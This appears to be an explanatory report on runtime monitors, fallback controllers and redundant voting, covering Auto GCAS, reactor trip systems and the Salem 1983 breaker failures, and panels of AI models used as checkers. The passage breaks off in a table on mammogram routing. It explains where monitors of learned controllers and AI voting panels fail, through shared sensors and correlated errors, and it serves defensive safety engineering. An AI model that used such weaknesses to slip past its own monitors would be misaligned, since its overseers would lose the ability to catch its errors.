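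A fallback controller that eventually brings the process back to safety may do so too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) sets a deadline by requiring the Lyapunov function *V* to shrink by at least a fraction *α* at every step, so after *k* steps it is no more than (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> times its starting value. With *α* = 0.1, it falls below a tenth of that value within 22 steps. A designer can choose *α* to meet the deadline and then look for the fallback with the largest recoverable set, which leaves the main controller the most freedom. The method uses linear approximations of the process, which are most accurate near the normal operating point.

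Bansal and colleagues work on the opposite weakness, monitors that intervene too often. They build on Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars in which a conventional laser-based detector checks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.1 m, it would be certain to find a half-metre box from 20 m away. To stop before reaching the box, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² could travel at no more than about 15 m/s (55 km/h), and any delay before braking would lower that limit. The only fallback is a full stop, and the car may make one when the network has made no error.

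In the new design, the monitor sends the network the constraint its action broke and requests another action. The car carries out the revised action if it passes the same check and stops otherwise. Revision cannot weaken the guarantee, because the monitor checks every action, but it takes time. The safety margin has to cover that time, just as the tank's margin covered the interval between checks.

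The most demanding recent trial used a full-size jet flown by a human pilot. Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor over five flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the monitor kept the aircraft between them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The same method had earlier stopped a small drone flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence. In principle, the monitor would work the same way on a neural network's commands. So far, however, the learned controllers in these studies have been on small machines that can usually stop, and the evidence from fast aircraft comes from human pilots.

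### Auto GCAS

The best evidence from routine use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too closely on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

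The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Many warnings also came too early, when the pilot had the dive under control, so pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

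Auto GCAS can take control of the aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. The system locates the aircraft on the map using satellite and inertial navigation, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. This is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the high-performance controller and the automatic recovery is the fallback. The system tests whether the aircraft is still recoverable by simulating that fallback.

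Checking the predicted path works better than setting a minimum altitude. A minimum high enough for the steepest, fastest dive would needlessly interrupt shallow ones, and a lower minimum would act too late in a steep one.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. As the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains, "do no harm" means that the system switches itself off when, for example, it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, since a pull-up based on a false attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. "Do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions because pilots might switch off a system that interfered with their flying, and it could then no longer protect them.

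Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with the pilot. Its developers had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles, and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The developers then set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers only about 50 to 165 metres in that time. An aircraft that close to the limit is almost certainly not where its pilot means it to be, so waiting removes most false alarms. The system can wait this long only because its fallback is fast and powerful.

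In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

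The pilot can help with a recovery, and can also override or disable the system. The first pilot it saved pulled back as well, reaching 7 g and recovering sooner than the automatic manoeuvre would have alone. Pilot intervention also carries a risk. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that an early test team let the pilot override the system at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. The team changed its mind after tests over varied terrain, in which even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. There is too little time left to correct a pilot's mistake, which bears on whether machines should have the last word in emergencies.

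According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, AFRL's development tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures. If those pull-ups were representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. Tests cannot measure how often the system will miss an emergency that nobody thought to test.

In the latest count, from 2 December 2026, Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older total, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Some of the pilots might have recovered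 unaided, though the student who lost consciousness in 2016 very probably would not have. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy is about to install it on two of its jets, as Aviation Week reports.

This record is stronger evidence for runtime assurance in general than for using it to supervise a learned controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the controller it supervises is a trained pilot who seldom comes near the limit. A neural network trained to fly as low and fast as possible might fly close to the limit all the time. The monitor would then have to be right thousands of times as often, with no pilot to notice its mistakes.

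### A learned controller in a nuclear plant

Andreas Bye, a researcher at the Halden human-factors project in Norway, applies similar reasoning to nuclear power. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses a learned controller from the chemical industry that regulated the level of a tank. Its developers used machine learning because a classic controller could not do the job, and after training it worked perfectly. Bye considers what a nuclear plant would require before using a similar controller.

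The main requirement is confinement, which means giving the controller only a few inputs and outputs. Engineers can then test it for exactly its intended use and know what it can affect. Nuclear risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Confinement and testing address the first two questions, and separate safety systems, such as automatic shutdown, limit the consequences. Engineers can then base the claim that the plant is safe on those traditional systems instead of on the learned controller.

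The argument works for a controller that always gives the same output for the same input, which Bye says engineers can treat much like other software. It does not extend to every kind of AI. Bye notes that 94% correct answers may be good enough for some uses of a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye also does not think the safety systems themselves, which engineers secure with varied equipment, analogue backups and mathematical proof, are ready for AI.

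Even with a strong safety system behind it, the learned controller has to be good. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 100,000 times it has to act. If the controller triggers it once a year, an accident will happen about once in 100,000 years, but if the controller triggers it once a day, that becomes about once in 274 years. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

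Bye also doubts that engineers will always know whether a system is confined. Software that only helps plan maintenance can affect safety even if it seems to be outside the control loop, because bad maintenance can leave a hidden fault that appears during an emergency. An AI tool that helps design a plant can build a false assumption into it. Bye therefore concludes that people must stay "in the loop", which for Bye includes operators who mostly monitor. Bye also raises the concern that operators who only watch may lose the skill to step in. Confinement can make a learned controller acceptable for a narrow task, but it is much harder to establish for software that many parts of the plant use.

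Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary for vehicles and drones in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. In their research agenda, large general-purpose models help interpret scenes and propose plans but do not control the machine directly. A Simplex monitor and a verified fallback guard the controller that operates the machine.

### When there is no safe fallback

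These monitors depend on a fallback that works. An aircraft cannot stop as a rover can, and a manoeuvre that saves one aircraft may not save another. Fighters can pull up steeply because their engines are powerful relative to the aircraft's weight. Larger transport aircraft and light civilian ones climb less well, so the FAA VAIL Project's design for them chooses among a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. Even a fighter's pull-up could take it into the path of another aircraft. AFRL's companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres, and its engineers had to work out which system should take priority when the two call for different manoeuvres.

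Some fallbacks protect against only one danger. Closing the inlet stops the tank from overflowing, but a tank that supplies cooling water to a machine will then eventually run dry. Its monitor also needs a minimum water level and a second action, such as starting a reserve pump. Other fallbacks, like an insulin pump's background rate, are safe only as a stopgap until someone takes over. If no action can keep the process safe, the recoverable set is empty and the monitor has no safe fallback to switch to. The safety case must then depend on the main controller.

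### Switching back and forth

Suppose the tank's monitor closes the valve at 8.9 m and hands control back as soon as the level drops to 8.89 m. The learned controller opens the valve, the level rises, and the monitor closes it again. This cycling may wear out the valve within weeks. As with the redesigned MCAS, the remedy is to hand control back only once the reading is well below the threshold, for example at 8 m.

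Besides wearing out parts, repeated switching between controllers can make a system unstable even though each controller would be stable by itself, as both Nesti and colleagues and Adhikary and Dey warn. Each controller may steady one part of the motion while briefly disturbing another, and badly timed switches can make these disturbances add up. Designers therefore have to analyse the switching as well as prove that the fallback is stable.

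Singletary and colleagues avoid abrupt switches by blending the pilot's command with the fallback's. The fallback's share is *e*<sup>−*βh*</sup>, where *h* is the recoverability score and *β* sets how sharply the fallback comes in. The fallback supplies about 5% of the command when *βh* is 3, 37% when it is 1, and all of it when it is 0, at the edge of the recoverable set. The pilot feels a gradual change and keeps partial control for longer. Blending can produce odd commands, because averaging "turn left" and "turn right" gives "straight on" until the fallback's share is large enough to determine the direction.

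### Wrong models and shared sensors

A monitor uses a model to predict what the process will do, so its guarantee holds only as far as the model is right. If the tank's valve ages and takes 6 seconds to close instead of 4, a monitor that switches at 8.9 m can let the water reach 10.4 m, even though all the software works as designed. The X-62 flights produced a milder case. In the model that Singletary and colleagues used, capping the commanded acceleration guarantees that the actual acceleration stays within the same limit. In flight, the actual acceleration exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, which was harmless there but is evidence that the guarantee held only approximately for the aircraft. The model also left out wind.

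Learned controllers make this harder to solve. Adhikary and Dey explain that engineers often use learning because the equations describe the real process poorly and a trained controller can tolerate the errors. But the monitor makes its predictions from a similar simplified model. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a model that gives a range of possible outcomes, so that the monitor can allow for the worst of them. For the tank, this would mean assuming that the valve may take anything from 4 to 6 seconds and switching at 8.5 m, which would reduce the tank's usable height by another 0.4 m.

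The monitor can also fail along with the controller it supervises if both use the same sensor, which is an example of common-cause failure. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 8 m, the learned controller keeps filling the tank and the monitor does not stop it. The 0.1 m allowance covers only small errors. Bansal and colleagues deliberately accept some of this risk by letting their monitor use the neural network's lane detection, which safety standards normally forbid. They allow this under stated conditions, treating lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither depends on the other. But both can still use the same sensor data, so one dirty lens could cause errors in both.

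Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, as AFRL notes, and it switches off when its data are in doubt. That is sensible with a pilot aboard, who will usually be flying safely. With an unverified network in charge, the same rule would remove the only protection just when the sensors had become unreliable, so a monitor whose data are in doubt should hand over to the fallback instead. This works for the tank, because the valve can be closed without knowing the level, but it would not work for a pull-up that depends on data about which way is up. An independent sensor is the more general remedy. A float switch at 9.1 m, wired straight to the tank's valve, would close it in time even if the main sensor had stuck, although it would still depend on the same valve.

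## Voting channels and automatic shutdown

The float switch gives the tank a second way to detect a rising level. Nuclear engineers fit a reactor with several separate sets of instruments for each danger and a rule for how many must indicate the danger before the reactor shuts down. The rule is meant to keep one bad instrument from preventing a necessary shutdown or causing an unnecessary one. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, they had to do so twice in four days because the automatic system had failed.

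### From sensor to control rods

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow. Several channels, each with its own instruments, measure the same quantity. An automatic shutdown, or trip, then works like this:

1. A sensor in each channel takes a reading.
2. The channel compares the reading with a setpoint, a fixed value at which protection must begin. If the reading crosses the setpoint, the channel trips, which counts as one vote for shutdown.
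3. Coincidence logic counts the votes and sends a trip signal if enough channels agree.
4. The signal opens the reactor trip breakers, switches that carry power to the mechanisms holding the control rods.
5. Without power, the mechanisms release the rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

A setpoint needs a margin on each side. Suppose the pressure normally stays below 160 bar, must never exceed 172 bar and can rise by 2 bar per second. If a trip takes 2 seconds to work and a sensor may read 1 bar too low, the setpoint can be no higher than 172 − 4 − 1 = 167 bar. If a sensor may also read 1 bar too high, a setpoint below 161 bar would cause trips in normal operation. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015) tells reviewers to check both margins.

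Under the same draft guidance, trip functions should typically fail in the tripped state, so a channel that loses power votes for shutdown, which is the reactor's safe state. Equipment that starts emergency cooling or seals the reactor building has no such obvious safe state, and the guidance allows much of it to leave pumps and valves as they are when it fails.

Several channels that measure the same quantity can all miss an accident that barely affects it. The NRC's *Reactor Trip System* (2015), a draft review plan, therefore calls for at least two ways to respond to each analysed accident, based on different measurements. If a coolant pump stops, for example, one set of channels might detect the falling flow and another the rising temperature.

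### The arithmetic of voting

Let *q* be the probability that a channel fails to trip when it should, and *s* the probability that a channel is tripped at a given moment when nothing is wrong. Assume for now that channels fail independently. Under a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, the reactor trips when at least *k* of its *n* channels vote to trip. A spurious trip, or false alarm, requires at least *k* false votes. A miss requires at least *n* − *k* + 1 failed channels, which leaves fewer than *k* working.

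With two channels and a one-out-of-two rule, the system misses only if both channels fail, which has probability *q*². It trips spuriously if either channel does, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)² = 2*s* − *s*². Under a two-out-of-two rule, the probability of a miss is 2*q* − *q*² and the probability of a spurious trip is *s*².

Under two-out-of-three voting, two wrong channels are enough to cause either kind of error. Exactly two channels can be wrong in three ways, each with probability *q*²(1 − *q*), and all three can be wrong in one way, with probability *q*³. The total probability of an error is therefore 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

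Two-out-of-four voting misses a needed shutdown only if at least three channels fail, which has probability 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴. Two false votes still cause a spurious trip. Four channels contain six possible pairs, so the probability of a spurious trip is close to 6*s*². The table gives the results when *q* and *s* are both 1%.

| Voting rule | Probability of a miss | Probability of a spurious trip | Misses at 1% | Spurious trips at 1% |
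|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | *q* | *s* | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| One-out-of-two | *q*² | 2*s* − *s*² | 1 in 10,000 | 199 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2*q* − *q*² | *s*² | 199 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 3*s*² − 2*s*³ | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-four | 4*q*³ − 3*q*⁴ | 6*s*² − 8*s*³ + 3*s*⁴ | 4 in 1,000,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

With two channels, designers can make missed trips rarer only by making spurious trips more common, and vice versa. With three channels, both errors are much rarer than with one. Adding a fourth cuts missed trips by a factor of 75 but doubles spurious trips, which is worthwhile for a plant that can stop safely.

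The fourth channel also helps during maintenance, because technicians have to test channels while the reactor is running. If they bypass one channel of four, the other three still vote two-out-of-three. Bypassing one of three leaves a two-out-of-two system, in which a single stuck channel blocks the shutdown. Technicians can instead put the channel under test into the tripped state, so one more vote shuts the reactor down. With four channels, this lowers the chance of a missed shutdown to 1 in a million but raises the chance of a spurious trip to about 3%.

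### Failures that channels share

The figure of 4 in a million holds only if the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several channels at once, for example when a technician calibrates all four sensors with the same faulty gauge.

Engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a channel's failures that strike every channel together. For two-out-of-four voting, the probability of a miss becomes approximately

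*βq* + 4[(1 − *β*)*q*]³

The first term represents shared failures, which voting cannot correct, and the second represents independent failures. If *q* is 1% and *β* is 5%, the shared term is 5 in 10,000 and the independent term is about 3 in a million. Misses are therefore more than 120 times as likely as they would be if all failures were independent.

Extra channels then help very little. One-out-of-two voting misses about 5.9 times in 10,000 and two-out-of-four about 5.0 times, and even a hundred channels could not reduce this below 5. Halving *β* would nearly halve the misses. Sharing affects spurious trips less, raising them from about 6 to 10 in 10,000 if 5% of false votes are also shared. The model is crude, since some causes disable two channels and leave the others working, but it shows that *β* matters most.

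Designers reduce *β* partly by separating the channels. The NRC's guidance calls for separate power sources and physical barriers between channels, and rules out shared switches and sensing lines. These measures limit the spread of a fire or an electrical fault, but they do not protect against a mistake that engineers have built into every channel.

Software makes such mistakes more likely to matter. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) warns that digital systems share more data and equipment than analogue ones and that a programming error can defeat the hardware's redundancy. Software faults are design errors, so they do not occur at random as failures from wear do. Four computers running the same faulty program on the same input will all give the same wrong answer, so for that fault *β* is effectively 1.

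### Salem, 1983

On 22 February 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when it lost an electrical supply. Water levels fell in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. The protection system correctly sent a signal to trip (shut down) the reactor, but neither breaker opened. Operators who had seen the levels dropping tripped the reactor by hand about 3 seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis of the two failures. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and operators tripped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds.

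The breakers were in series, so either one could have cut power to the rods. Both had jammed at the latch of a device called the undervoltage trip attachment. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the breakers had also failed on 9 January, and workers had then applied an unapproved lubricant that may have made them stick. More sensors would not have helped, because the breakers failed after the sensor channels had voted for a shutdown.

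Each breaker had two opening mechanisms, an undervoltage coil that opened the breaker when the coil lost current and a shunt coil that opened it when the coil received current. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coil, whereas the manual switch operated both. The operators succeeded because their switch also operated the shunt coil, whose mechanism had not jammed. A manual switch connected only to the undervoltage coil would probably have failed too, however alert the operators were.

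The undervoltage coil was fail-safe against a power cut, which would make it open the breaker, but it gave no protection against a stuck latch. The shunt coil has the opposite weakness because it needs power, so the two work well together.

The NRC analysis contains a realistic figure for shared failures. Its model normally gives the first breaker train a 0.15% chance of failing, and the second a 19% chance of failing once the first has failed. Both therefore fail in about 2.8 of every 10,000 demands, compared with about 2 in a million if they were independent. The model also assumes a 10% chance that operators will not trip the reactor by hand. From these and other assumptions, the NRC estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage in each event, given that the breakers had failed. That may be too high, because the analysts did not adjust the model for the reactor's low power.

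The NRC then required plants of Salem's type, and those of another manufacturer, to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. It also required all plants to test their diverse trip features independently. If a test operates both coils together, a working shunt coil can hide a jammed undervoltage latch. The NRC had already warned plants about closely related problems in two bulletins and a circular between 1977 and 1981.

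### What the standards require

IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets the main US design rules for reactor safety systems. Applications filed since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition. Older plants may follow its predecessor, IEEE 279, or in some cases the terms of their original licences.

Under the single-failure criterion, no single failure within the safety system may prevent a protective action. Reviewers assume that equipment not qualified for accident conditions will behave in whatever way makes the situation worse, add every failure the accident itself would cause, and then add one random failure. NRC guidance also requires them to count any failure that testing cannot detect. Two-out-of-two voting cannot satisfy the criterion, because one stuck channel would block the trip.

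The Salem breakers would pass a simple version of this test, since either could fail without preventing a shutdown. Failures with a shared cause therefore need a separate rule. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a rule proposed in December, would adopt a newer edition of the standard that requires designers to address common-cause failures capable of defeating a safety function. The NRC would treat the edition's list of methods for doing so as guidance. Its current policy also lets applicants use risk estimates to justify measures other than diverse equipment. That flexibility could avoid needless complexity, but the estimates depend heavily on *β*, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. These rules may change further, since the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and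 Siting Practices* is part of a wholesale revision of its regulations.

The completion rule requires a protective action, once started, to run to completion. Designers meet it with a "seal-in", a circuit that holds the trip command even if the reading returns to normal. Without one, pressure hovering around the setpoint could repeatedly start and cancel the same action. The NRC allows a short delay while the system confirms that a command is valid, provided the response is still fast enough. Operators can still deliberately intervene later, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they wrongly cut back the emergency cooling.

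A third rule covers manual initiation. In *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), the NRC's predecessor, called for control-room switches that start each protective action as a whole, including any supporting systems and the correct sequence of steps, so that an operator does not have to close a dozen valves one by one. The manual path should depend on as little equipment as possible and share as little as possible with the automatic path, preferably only the devices that carry out the action. At Salem, the two paths shared the breakers, so keeping them separate up to that point would not have been enough. The manual shutdown worked because of a difference inside the breaker.

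The NRC's reviewers judge designs mainly against fixed rules and treat reliability calculations as extra support, so meeting a calculated target is not enough by itself. This is sensible because, as the arithmetic above shows, an optimistic guess about *β* can make a system look a hundred times safer than it is.

### Stopping and restarting

For shutdown, the operator and the automatic system form a one-out-of-two vote. Either can trip the reactor, and neither can block the other's trip. If the automatic system fails on 5 demands in 10,000 and operators fail to act in 10% of those cases, both fail only 5 times in 100,000. This assumes that whatever disabled the automatic system doesn't also disable the manual path, and that operators have enough time to act. The drawback is that operators' spurious trips add to those of the automatic system.

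Restarting works more like a two-out-of-two vote. The conditions that caused the trip must have cleared, and people must deliberately reset the system and withdraw the rods. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is a gate for restarting but not for stopping. If the machine could restart the reactor by itself, a sensor that recovered briefly could undo a shutdown before anyone knew why the reactor had shut down.

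Bypasses follow the same pattern. Some trips that are necessary at full power would prevent a normal startup, so operators may block them temporarily. When the protection is needed again, the system must restore it automatically. Under the NRC guidance, the operator "shall have no role in such removal" of the bypass, so nobody can leave the protection off by forgetting to restore it.

Requiring a person to decide whether to restart a reactor does not guarantee a good decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that after the failure on 22 February, Salem's control-room indications and computer data showed that the breakers had not opened, but the staff did not realise it. The manual trip had worked and the staff had an electrical fault to investigate, and they restarted the reactor with the same defective breakers. The breakers failed again less than 72 hours after the first failure.

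The NRC responded by making the restart check more demanding. It required plants to have a procedure for analysing every unplanned shutdown and deciding when a restart was safe, and equipment to record the data needed for the analysis. It also listed short-term actions that had to be completed before Salem could start up. These requirements turn a general duty to be careful into specific questions, such as whether each breaker opened and which signal opened it.

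### Several AI models voting together

The same reliability arithmetic applies to the panels of AI models that developers now use to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a beta factor to three AI agents whose answers go to a majority vote. The agents may share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data, and any of these can lead them to make the same error. Adding agents also cannot reduce the panel's failure rate below that of the voting software, just as extra sensors could not have opened Salem's breakers.

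Asking one model the same question several times adds almost nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) estimates the correlation between voters' underlying tendencies to err, using 174,384 votes collected from 28 language models on whether to approve claims, solutions and programs. A correlation of 0 means that the voters err independently, and 1 means that they err on the same cases. The median was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and the average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

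In Li and Hai's simplified model, even with an unlimited number of voters, each with accuracy *p* and correlation *ρ*, the majority is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time. If the voters were independent, this error rate would fall towards zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce a panel's number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors (*ρ*) was 0.391. Using *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), Kohli calculated that the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected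 if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the models are now old, and people disagree on many of the items, so the exact figures may not apply to a newer panel on a clearer task.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the others.

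Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the result is 0.5% if the errors are independent and at most 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' text answers, it is about 2.1%. When they read the models' internal activity instead, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading it, they rose slightly.

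When errors are rare, the correlation between two channels is roughly the chance that one fails given that the other has, so it corresponds to *β*. With correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, AI models would share a larger fraction of their failures than the Salem breakers, which had a *β* of 0.19 in the NRC's model. If 30% of failures were shared, two-out-of-four voting among models that each miss 1% of dangers would miss about 3 in 1,000. That is roughly three times better than one model, whereas independent channels would be about 2,500 times better. The comparison is rough, because researchers measured these correlations on tasks where the models erred far more often than 1% of the time.

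The average correlation between pairs can understate the danger of a whole panel failing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them missed the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but no vote among the models' answers could have got them right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so progress may lower *q* while raising *β*.

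Voting can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch decision program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. This time AI coding agents wrote the program. Forty-eight versions passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Yet majority votes of three versions failed on 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for single versions, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. If versions with that average failure rate had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one case in the million. Voting therefore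 gave only part of its possible benefit, but cutting failures by two-thirds is useful when extra versions are cheap to produce.

The number of votes required also matters. Two-out-of-four shutdown voting lets a reactor keep running only while at least three channels indicate that it is safe, a stricter standard than a simple majority. Li and Hai found that adjusting the threshold to the relative severity of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and to the measured correlations, cut losses by about 16% compared with majority voting. Most of the reduction came from accounting for severity. A panel that approves a drug dose should therefore need more votes to go ahead than to stop, provided that delay is safe for the patient.

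Salem suggests catching shared errors with a check that works differently, since more copies of the same voter would repeat the same mistakes. An actual test can check a program's output, and a second sensor can check a model's reading of a gauge. A person can also provide such a check, but may simply adopt a unanimous panel's answer if they see it before examining the case. Their vote is more independent if they judge the case first.

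## Thresholds and routing for automated scorers

A cancer risk score affects a patient's care only through a rule that connects it to an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, under which the clinic calls the patient back for tests only if the score reaches a chosen value. A routing rule uses the score to decide who examines the case, for example two radiologists, one or none. Both rules are procedural limits on what the score can be used to decide.

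### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

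If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should act on any probability above 1/50, or 2%. If the two are equally bad, it should act only if the disease is more likely than not. A hospital that acts at 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there chose that ratio.

Researchers often choose thresholds in other ways. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation in which researchers chose a threshold because it would spare radiologists about half of the examinations. This method fixes the workload first, and the number of missed cancers then depends on the resulting threshold.

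### Why the scores must be calibrated

A scorer is calibrated if about 2% of the patients it scores at 2% have the disease, about 10% of those it scores at 10%, and so on. The threshold rule depends on calibration. If a scorer gives 4% to patients whose real risk is 1%, a clinic with a 2% threshold will recall all of them even though their risk is below the threshold.

The usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), does not test calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving a set of well-calibrated probabilities would make them all wrong without changing the AUC.

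A move to a new population can have the same effect. Suppose a clinic where 3 women in 1,000 have breast cancer adopts a scorer calibrated on a population where 6 in 1,000 do. If tumours and healthy tissue look the same in both places, the odds of cancer at any given score are about half what they were. A reported risk of 2% now corresponds to an actual risk of about 1%, although the AUC is unchanged.

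Many products do not report a probability. Transpara, a widely studied mammography scorer, has a version that sorts examinations into ten groups of roughly equal size, so a score of 10 means "in about the top tenth". To apply the threshold rule, a clinic needs to know the cancer rate in each group. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives the vendor's expected rates for a three-band version as 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the low band, 4 in the intermediate band and 167 in the elevated band. At a 2% threshold, only the elevated band would justify action. These rates are averages for whole bands, and a clinic would have to check them against its own patients.

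### Routing by score band

A system can also send a case to a human reader instead of acting or doing nothing. Let *R* be the cost of one reading, and assume for now that the reader is always right. Reading has the lowest expected cost when *p* lies between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*. If a reading costs 1 unit, a false recall 20 and a missed cancer 2,000, a person should read every image with a probability between 0.05% and 95%. Without a reader, the clinic would have to recall everyone above about 1%. Because a reading costs much less than a mistake, a person should examine nearly every uncertain case.

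Real readers miss some cancers. A reader who finds 70% of them saves only 0.7*pM* by reading an image, so the lower boundary rises from 0.05% to about 0.07%.

In an invented programme, 10,000 mammograms include 60 cancers. The scorer puts 9,000 images, containing 6 of the cancers, into a low-risk band. The other 1,000 images contain 54 cancers and always go to two readers. Each reader finds 70% of the cancers in the low-risk band.

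| Readers for the low band | Total readings | Cancers missed in the low band |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 20,000 | Between 0.5 and 1.8 |
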